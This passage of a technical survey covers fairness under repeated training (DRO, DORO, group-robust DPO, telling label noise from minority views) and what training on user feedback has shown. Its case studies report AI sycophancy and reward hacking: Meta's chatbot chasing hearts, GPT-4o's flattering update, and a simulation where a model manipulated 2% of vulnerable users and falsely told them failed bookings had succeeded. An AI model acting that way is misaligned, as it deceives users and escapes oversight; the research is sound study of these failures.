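where ν′ is the slope of the retention function and ρ measures how strongly a change in the groups' shares alters their losses through retraining. In the example, the two groups' losses have slopes of 2 and −2 at the midpoint and the average loss has a curvature of 2, so ρ = (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.632/0.368, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, any disturbance grows.

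Patient users make the problem worse in this example. If ν(R) = exp(−R/2), then at the balanced point 61% of users stay and the imbalance grows by 21% a round. If ν(R) = exp(−2R), only 14% stay, and the evenly split newcomers shrink the imbalance by about a third each round.

Whether equal treatment is stable also depends on the loss. If the loss is the distance instead of its square, the model with the lowest average loss matches the larger group's preference, however small the difference in size, and no retention function makes equal treatment stable.

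### Training against the worst nearby population

A developer who knew the groups could give them equal weight, but often nobody has recorded them or knows in advance which differences between users will matter. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains the model for the worst case among populations close to the observed one.

A nearby population is a reweighted version of the observed one. Each response gets a weight w, and the weights average 1. The distance between the two populations is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (w − 1)². The set contains every reweighted population at distance r or less.

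The radius has to be large enough for the smallest group to become the whole population. If the smallest group's share is at least α, Hashimoto and colleagues set

r = (1/α − 1)²,

which is 16 for a share of 20%. The worst-case loss over the set is then at least as high as the loss of any group with that share or more, so lowering it puts a ceiling on every group's loss.

This radius of 16 is larger than it needs to be. Turning a 20% group into the whole population gives its members a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0, so the distance is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4. A radius of 16 also covers groups as small as 6%, so training protects smaller groups than the developer intended.

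Nobody has to search through all these populations. The worst-case loss equals the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of

C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η, where C = √(1 + r).

This is the dual form of the problem. Responses with a loss below η drop out, and the rest contribute the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds η. With η = 0.5, a response with a loss of 0.4 has no effect on the gradient, and one with a loss of 1.5 gets ten times as much weight in the gradient as one with a loss of 0.6. A developer can train with ordinary gradient steps at several values of η and keep the value that gives the lowest total. If the loss is convex, a binary search finds the best η.

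Suppose 90% of users want an output of −1, 10% want +1, and the loss is the distance between the model's output and what the user wants. Minimizing the average loss gives an output close to −1, while DRO gives one close to 0, which is equally far from what each group wants.

Keeping losses low also keeps groups from disappearing. Suppose a group makes up more than 20% of users and 30% of newcomers, and no group keeps more than half its users from one round to the next. Under Hashimoto and colleagues' formula, the first group's share stays above 20% as long as at least a quarter of its members stay each round. They acknowledge that such a condition would be hard for a developer to verify.

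### One simulation and one survey

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each, and a simple classifier sorts their data into two classes. One boundary works well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone is no better than guessing for the other. Users leave in proportion to the classifier's errors. Training on the average starts with similar, high accuracy for both groups, but chance differences build up, and in most runs the shrinking group's accuracy falls rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, that group's accuracy stays at about 80%. Even when one group was cut to 1% of the data, DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 75%.

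The study with people tested autocomplete, the feature that suggests the next word. The researchers trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, using five mixtures that ranged from 10% to 90% African-American English, with the rest in Standard American English. They used two training methods for each mixture, which gave ten systems. Each online worker used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The study collected 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of system and dialect.

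The researchers fitted curves to these answers and used them to simulate many rounds of users staying and leaving. With DRO, users of the minority dialect had a median satisfaction of 4.0, compared with 3.7 for training on the average, and 85% of them stayed instead of 70%. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly among users of the majority dialect.

The answers came from real people, but the long-run dynamics were simulated. No worker could come back or leave for good, and saying "yes" in a paid task committed them to nothing. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so the workers did not necessarily write that way themselves.

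Under DRO, workers in the minority-dialect group ended up more satisfied than those in the majority-dialect group. Equalising losses alone would not explain this. Workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss counted both kinds of word equally, so it was only a rough guide to satisfaction.

### When users can go elsewhere

In the retention model, people who leave drop out of the model entirely, but in a market they may switch to a competitor, which then learns from them. *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) studies several services that share no data. Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses a service at random with a fixed probability and otherwise picks the one with the lowest loss for them. Only the chosen service sees the user's data, and it then takes one gradient step.

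The total loss is the average loss people have with the services they choose. Su and Dean prove that if the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, the services' models converge to points where the gradient of this total is zero, even without any information about each other. If users always choose well, each model at such a point is the best one for the people who currently choose it. Users may still be divided poorly between services, because the total loss is not convex even when each user's loss is convex.

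Suppose two services compete for three equally large groups, which want x = 0, 4 and 9. If the services start at 0 and 7, the middle group chooses the second one. That service moves to 6.5, halfway between its two groups, and the middle group still prefers it. The average squared loss is 4.17. If the first service had attracted the middle group instead, the services would have settled at 2 and 9, with an average loss of 2.67. Each service is already at the best point for its own users, so the average loss is at a local optimum and neither service can reach the better arrangement by small steps.

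Su and Dean simulated users' choices with real film ratings and US census records. Training each service only on its own users' data gave a lower total loss than training every service on everyone's data when users mostly chose the best service, but sharing data worked better when they mostly chose at random. In the census test, adding services made the services more accurate for their own users but less accurate for the population as a whole.

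Leaving therefore does users little harm if another service has learned to serve them, but it does harm them if there are fewer services than kinds of user, or if they cannot switch. A developer cannot tell from its own data whether leaving harmed them, because they disappear from the data either way.

### Ten dissenting responses in a hundred

DRO protects people whose responses the model predicts badly by giving those responses more weight. But the model also predicts mistaken labels badly, so methods for handling noise give badly predicted responses less weight. Suppose a model gives a recorded choice a probability of 10%. Ordinary training pushes the model towards that choice with a strength of 0.9. The flipping-aware DPO described earlier, assuming that 10% of labels are wrong, reduces this to 0.4, while DRO would raise the choice's weight relative to the other responses.

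Suppose 100 people each compare answers A and B once, anonymously, and 90 choose A. This could happen if everyone prefers A but carelessly chooses B 10% of the time, or if a tenth of the population consistently prefers B and nobody makes mistakes.

Ordinary training matches the observed rate. Robust DPO, assuming 10% errors, corrects the rate to (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = 100%. DRO that protects groups of 10% can put all its weight on the ten people who chose B whenever the model favours A, so it settles where the two answers are equally likely. If the policy follows the fitted reward with β = 1 and an even reference, people get the answer they really prefer this often:

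| Training | Gives A | Everyone, if mistakes were careless | Everyone, if a tenth prefer B | Those who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO, assuming 10% errors | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| DRO for groups of 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the ten were careless, DRO gives everyone the worse answer half the time to protect a group that does not exist. But robust DPO removes the only answer the ten like if they meant what they said.

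Each person chooses A with probability 0.9 in both worlds, so we cannot tell from the responses which world is real, as with the earlier example of a 74% observed rate. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any test based only on such responses must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

Another explanation they give is that some people have no preference but the form requires them to choose. If 80% prefer A and the other 20% toss a coin, the result is again 90 to 10. The sensible response might then be to ask a clearer question.

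The proof concerns people who answer the same question. If a minority writes in its own dialect or asks about different things, a flexible model can learn how to respond to those requests without knowing who sent them. The autocomplete systems had some of these clues, because the earlier words in a tweet often indicate its dialect.

### What can tell a mistake from a minority view

Asking the same people again can show whether the B answers came from carelessness or from a minority who prefer B. If all 100 labellers are careless and their mistakes are independent, about 18 will change their answer when they repeat the comparison, and only about one will choose B both times. If there is a minority who prefer B, everyone will repeat their first answer, including the ten who chose B. Asking 20 of the 100 again would usually be enough, since there is only a 2% chance that 20 careless labellers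 would all repeat their first answers.

Real cases are often a mixture of carelessness and persistent disagreement. To measure the persistent part, Saravanan and colleagues take the rate at which two different people disagree and subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The result is half the persistent disagreement, which they define as the variance between people in their average answer, scoring A as +1 and B as −1. In both worlds, two different people disagree 18% of the time. The difference is zero for the careless labellers, who disagree with themselves equally often, and 18 percentage points for the divided population, whose members never disagree with themselves.

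The measurement assumes that people don't rely on their first answer when they give the second. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look consistent, as will someone who misreads the instructions the same way every time. Saravanan and colleagues caution that persistent disagreement does not always reflect a real difference in values. Their method also needs a "no preference" button to detect people who choose at random because they have no view. They tested the method only on simulated data.

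Recording who gave each label, even under a code number, provides similar evidence without repeating questions. Suppose a second question on the same theme also gets 10 dissenters out of 100. About one person would dissent on both questions if the dissents were independent mistakes, but as many as ten could if they came from a consistent minority. Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO, described earlier, relies on labels linked this way. However, someone who clicks at random will also dissent repeatedly, so it helps to include some questions with known answers to identify such people.

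Group labels help distinguish real disagreement from carelessness if the dissent is concentrated in one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 people come from one country and all ten dissenters are among them. If the dissenters were chosen at random, this would happen about once in 100 million times. But dissent may follow a difference that nobody recorded, so an even spread across countries does not prove carelessness.

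Outside checks use people's reasons as well as their answers. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled how the sentences in each pair were related and explained each label. In a second round they judged their own labels and explanations, and a label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected every explanation for it. This removed 129 of 878 distinct labels, or about 15%. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so much of the disagreement remained after people had corrected themselves. The check can fail, since people in Wu's experiment with swapped answers often defended choices they had never made.

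*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that led them to call a post hateful or merely offensive. Highlights from people who chose different labels overlapped by 0.586 on average, compared with 0.568 for people who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the disagreement came from misreading, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, which suggests that they read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful.

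Before choosing a method, a developer may also want to know whether the task has one right answer for everyone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test of whether a set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or as if individuals differed systematically. Correcting errors makes sense in the first case, and modelling the differences makes sense in the second.

### Training for the worst-served known group

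When developers know the groups, they can protect them directly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over policies: the highest, over groups, of the group's average DPO loss.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it samples a comparison, multiplies the weight of the group it came from by the exponential of a step size times the loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the policy with a gradient step multiplied by the group's weight, correcting for group size so that small groups are not disadvantaged. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size of 1 and no correction for size, one update for each group changes the weights to 31% and 69%. After three updates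 for each group at the same losses, the weights are 8% and 92%.

For convex losses, the worst-group loss of the average of the models produced during training approaches the lowest possible value, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T steps. This result applies when only the last layer of a language model is trained, but not when the whole model is trained.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version based on IPO with a 2-billion-parameter model and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary IPO, this version improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that started out behind.

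The test was easier for the method than real feedback would be. The researchers treated each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected, which removed both careless answers and minority opinions within each country. The prompt also named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one.

Protecting the worst-served group sacrifices more average performance when the model has to give everyone the same answer. Suppose the 90% who prefer A and the 10% who prefer B are two labelled groups, but the model does not know which group it is answering. Ordinary training gives losses of 0.11 for the larger group and 2.30 for the smaller one. Worst-group training gives both a loss of 0.69, which raises the average loss from 0.33 to 0.69. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be too conservative and offer a setting that trades worst-group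 performance for average performance, but they leave open how to choose it. They find that their method has no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

Even with group labels, noise remains a problem for worst-group training. Suppose everyone in one group prefers A, but its labellers make random mistakes 30% of the time. No model can predict their labels with an average log loss below 0.61. Worst-group training then keeps giving this group weight after there is nothing left to learn from it. Another group with perfectly consistent labels could have a loss as high as 0.61 without affecting the objective, although the model would be giving that group's choices a probability of only about 54%. A developer could avoid this by comparing each group's loss with that of a model trained for that group alone.

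Even training a separate model for each group does not necessarily serve the groups equally well. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes adapting four base models to particular groups with DPO, using the same amount of training for each group. The models became better at predicting every group's most common survey answers, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened, whether people were grouped by income, marital status, politics or other characteristics. The gains did reflect the groups' own views, since after DPO a model picked its own group's most common answer 41% of the time and another group's 28% of the time.

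Overall averages can hide such gaps. *MixDPO* (2026) examined a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO on two datasets of human preferences. For education groups that supplied few comparisons, the model tended to favour their preferred answers by smaller margins. The average over all comparisons hid this poor fit because these groups had little effect on it. Reporting results for each group reveals the problem without making the model worse for the majority.

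When group labels are missing, a developer can try to infer the groups. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) did this within RLHF and then trained for the worst-served inferred group, which worked better than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, inferred groups may reflect how difficult the data is for the model rather than who the people are.

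### Discarding outliers before protecting a minority

Hashimoto and colleagues warned that an adversary could create high-loss data that looks just like a minority group. They left open whether any method could both be fair to unknown groups and resist outliers. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed how serious the problem was using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data. After the researchers removed the 1,000 worst-fitting records out of 5,049, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but DRO got much worse.

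Their remedy, DORO, sorts each batch of data by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. This assumes that the examples with the highest losses are errors and that those with the next highest come from people the model serves badly.

The results below are percentages of correct predictions, overall and for the worst-served group. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and CivilComments contains online comments that people have rated for toxicity.

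| Training | COMPAS overall / worst | CelebA overall / worst | CivilComments overall / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On CelebA, DORO raised the worst group's accuracy by 14 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered overall accuracy by 13. On the comments, it gained about 3 points for the worst group and lost 2 overall. The differences between DRO and DORO on these two datasets are within the margin of error. Discarding outliers helped more with a simpler version of DRO, which trains on the worst-served fraction α of the data. It raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on the comments.

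Neither method used group labels in training, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the final model and its settings. They found that choosing a model without group labels was very hard, so a developer without them could expect smaller gains.

Their theory also shows how little noise the approach can tolerate. Let σ² be a limit on the average squared loss. They prove that the worst group's loss is at most three times the trimmed worst-case loss or

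(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

whichever is larger. For a group with a 10% share, the second figure is 3.0σ at 1% noise and 10σ at 10% noise. But a group of that size cannot have an average loss above 3.2σ anyway, so the guarantee says nothing once noise exceeds about 1%, or roughly a ninth of the group's share.

The 100 responses show what happens as noise becomes as common as the minority. Suppose a developer applies the simpler version of DORO with α = 10%. If it discards the five worst-fitting responses, the five remaining dissenters still make the model give A and B equally often. If it discards nine, the model gives A 89% of the time. If it discards ten, the model always gives A. A small change in ε, the fraction discarded, therefore determines whether the method protects the minority.

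Later work has looked for methods that handle both problems at once. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) requires that a method reduce to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers, and to ordinary outlier-resistant training when the population does not shift. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still describes standard DRO for unknown groups as inherently vulnerable to outliers, and proposes a model for data with both problems. Such methods can succeed when errors look different from a minority's responses, for example because they are rarer or more extreme. They cannot distinguish the two worlds behind the 100 responses, because the errors and the minority's choices are identical there.

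The developer could estimate the random error rate by asking people the same question again. If 18% change their answer, random mistakes could account for all ten dissenters who favour B, and there is no sign of a minority to protect. If only 2% change, the error rate is about 1%, so the developer can discard one response in a hundred and keep nine of the ten that favour B.

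## What training on real and simulated user feedback has shown

Developers can pay labellers to answer the same question twice, but ordinary users react once, if at all. Companies have trained chatbots on those reactions, and two have described what went wrong. Researchers have also simulated users, which lets them follow the training loop for much longer.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to attract more of them. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. Hearts clustered in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and people often gave them when saying goodbye. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated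 more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

Researchers trained a small Llama model to predict whether a reply would get a heart from a user. They used it to score replies from ten earlier chat models on a fixed set of prompts, and the models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their rates of hearts in live tests. However, none of the ten models had been trained to raise that score. The predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

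The team then trained three versions of a larger model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
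| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained for hearts. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues trace the goodbyes to the training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

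Farewells alone cannot explain the 28% rise. Even if the extra farewells drew hearts at twice the usual rate, they would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. The researchers also noticed a more cheerful tone, and the rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the rate measures hearts per message, so it would also rise if conversations became shorter. For example, if users give one heart per 100 conversations and the average conversation shrinks from 10 replies to 7.8, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.128% even though the number of hearts stays the same. Counting hearts per user would show whether this happened.

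Of the four outcomes, this result best fits a model that does well on the wrong objective, because the rate of hearts rose as intended while the side effects grew with the weight on hearts. The experiment trained only one model per weight, so it cannot rule out a local optimum. It also covered only one round, so it does not show where repeated training would lead. Another round might have reduced the needless farewells, because the new data would include many that got no heart. It might also have made them more common if the people they annoyed had stopped using the chatbot.

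### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards flattery. The company calls this an early assessment and does not blame the ratings alone.

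The company's tests before release missed the problem. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a live test, a small number of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' positive signals and released the model.

OpenAI says that its live tests lacked the right signals. Its description of them suggests a more specific weakness. The tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. If such ratings favour agreeable answers, a test that counts them shares the bias of the training signal and can't check it independently.

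Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned early trials with volunteers for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

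A wrong objective again seems the most likely explanation, but the company's account isn't enough to confirm it, because the update changed several things at once and the account includes no results for the same update without the thumbs reward. Flattery might also have changed what users asked for, which could have made the flattering model a stable point, but the company withdrew the model too soon for anyone to find out.

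### A simulation in which the model singled out 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated several rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One language model played the users and rated the answers of another, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The conversations covered emotional support, personal decisions, politics and travel bookings. When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the Llama model learned to give such answers within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

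The researchers then made only 2% of users in the emotional-support conversations open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and behaved harmfully only towards them.

The model could give each kind of user a different answer, so ratings from the other 98% had little effect on how it treated the 2%. Average ratings would barely reveal the problem, because even if approval among the 2% rose from 30% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not distinguish this model from the original.

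Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the test scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, when the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error, the model trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, while the model trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

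The cause appears to be a wrong objective rather than an unlucky starting point. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful under the same kind of training. But the researchers decided which simulated users would reward harm, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. The reports from Meta and OpenAI add evidence that real users sometimes reward warmth or agreement over substance, though they mostly describe average behaviour and leave open whether the models singled out particular users.

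### Are users' replies too noisy to train on?

Users also give feedback in words, for example by asking the model to add a missing label to a chart. Researchers disagree about whether this feedback helps training, partly because they have compared different things.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They then used a model to find 20,000 conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in those conversations, wrote two sets of new answers, one with the user's complaint in view and one from scratch. They trained two smaller models on each set and repeated the experiment with a second source of conversations.

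Including the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users. The largest gap was between 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow explicit instructions less closely. Praise was also a questionable signal, because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

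Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different method. It needs no rewritten answers. For each token, or piece of text, in the old answer, the method compares the probability the model gives it with and without the user's next message in view:

push on a token = log(probability with the message / probability without it).

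Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets an explanation as well, and complains. If the complaint lowers the model's probability for a word in the explanation from 0.6 to 0.2, the training signal for that word is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.10, so training makes the word less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns little from it.

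After training on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model improved on five benchmark measures by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained at most 1.4 points and lost slightly on two measures. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the conversations containing feedback gained 8.2 points on one measure but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding problems.

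Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model with itself before training. Liu and colleagues used a tougher standard, in which feedback had to improve on fresh answers from a stronger model. Their feedback-trained models also improved on their own results from before training in six of eight tests, although some of the improvement came from the stronger model. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because complaints can contain useful information without improving on what a stronger model would write without them.

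The disagreement may also stem from how answers were judged. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% and 86.3%. When the feedback came from real conversations, the small model resolved 53% of the problems with it and 26% without it.

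Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. With real feedback and the larger model, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision only 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues also used language models as judges, so they may have missed some benefits of feedback. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method for deciding whether a revision had fixed a problem agreed much less with human checks on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24) than on planted errors (0.81). These comparisons also concern revised answers, and training on such answers could have different effects.

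Noise in test labels can hide progress in the same way. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models for Meta's social chatbot against single annotators' choices, training raised accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.8 points.

Some useful feedback should not change the model's answers for everyone. For example, a user who asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe has not found an error in the original. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded such cases, leaving about half of the real feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead use corrections to change the model's default behaviour, while a second component learns when optional refinements apply. Their method does not train the model towards feedback that is unclear, contradictory or unrelated to the original request.

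Training once on old conversations cannot show where repeated rounds of feedback and training would settle. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested continuing updates with a simulated user whose preferences reversed after 250 interactions. The model quickly reversed what it had learned, so its earlier training had not locked it in. But this user gave clear and consistent feedback, and no second group of users wanted the opposite.

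### When a small model improves and when it decays

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) repeatedly trained small models in 127 simulated runs, some lasting a year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where a model with 0.6 billion parameters bought products for users. The model's score started at about 13 out of 100.

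When training used the true outcome to judge the model's work, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there for the rest of the two-week runs. One such run continued for a year and ended at 61. When the model judged its own work, its average score rose to 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. Letting it see the user's reaction before judging did not prevent the decline, and five runs of this kind that lasted a year ended at an average of 5. The score also declined with each of four designs for the trainable part of the model.

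Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge attempts from the user's request and reaction. One version often mistook politeness for approval. In three of its five runs, the model trained for a single night on one to three failed attempts for which users had thanked it before giving up, and its score fell to between 0 and 3.

A later version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 with true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failures. This judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the true outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but nobody has tested this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

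The results were worse when users couldn't see whether the model had succeeded. In a customer-service simulation, customers often sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed to make the right change in a database. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other tasks.

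This adds to the booking example in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Even users who aren't suggestible can reward failure if they are polite and can't check the result.

In these experiments, learning from users worked only when the users could see the outcome and the judge kept failures out of the training data, and even then the gains might not last. Early mistakes were especially damaging. Across 20 shopping runs with a separate judge, seven models were trained on a failure on the first night, and six ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

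Across 97 runs, models with a higher share of failures among their lessons in the first two weeks tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The judges also differed in more than accuracy, since models trained on true outcomes got no second attempts at failed tasks, while the others did.

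The collapsed runs suggest that training on a wrong objective can leave a model stuck, with too few successes to learn from. Most of what the shopping models learned was simply to complete a purchase, but wrong labels taught some of them to stop buying. These models bought something in only 4% of test tasks, compared with 19% before training. At that rate, a day's 30 tasks would yield about one purchase, and not necessarily a good one. Models trained on true outcomes from the same starting point behaved much better. A researcher could give a collapsed model correct labels to test whether it is stuck even with the right objective. If it recovered, the wrong labels would have been what kept its performance low.

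### Several rounds with real users

Nie and colleagues came closer to testing the whole loop with real people. They released eight versions of their chatbot after its public launch in July 2024, gathering new conversations as they went. In week-long comparisons, seven of the eight increased engagement. The clearest setback was version 12, which barely changed how regularly people used the chatbot (+0.05%) and reduced active users' engagement by 2.9%.

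The win rates had been a warning sign. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50% to 65%, while another trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team adjusted its annotation guidelines and training data and aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. Later versions increased engagement again, but people had to notice and correct the error first.

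The team also explains why it did not train the policy directly on user signals. People seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so training on these signals would teach a model to give long answers instead of asking questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, much as users of Meta's other chatbot gave hearts when saying goodbye. The ratio of positive to negative signals varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score well from the topic alone, regardless of the answer's quality.

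This project combined repeated training with a changing population of real users, but it did not isolate the effect of that change. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. The engagement figures are averages over whoever was using the chatbot at the time, so they don't show which users had joined, left or changed their minds. Week-long comparisons between successive versions also cannot show whether training had settled at a stable point.

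Some products already retrain much faster. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should never stop learning, cites Cursor's Tab, a code-completion tool with an update cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. That speed makes repeated training practical but does not show what repeated training does over time. To find out, a company could give a randomly chosen group of users a very different model for several months. It would need to record who left each group and how users' requests changed, and to measure quality with something other than the training signal.
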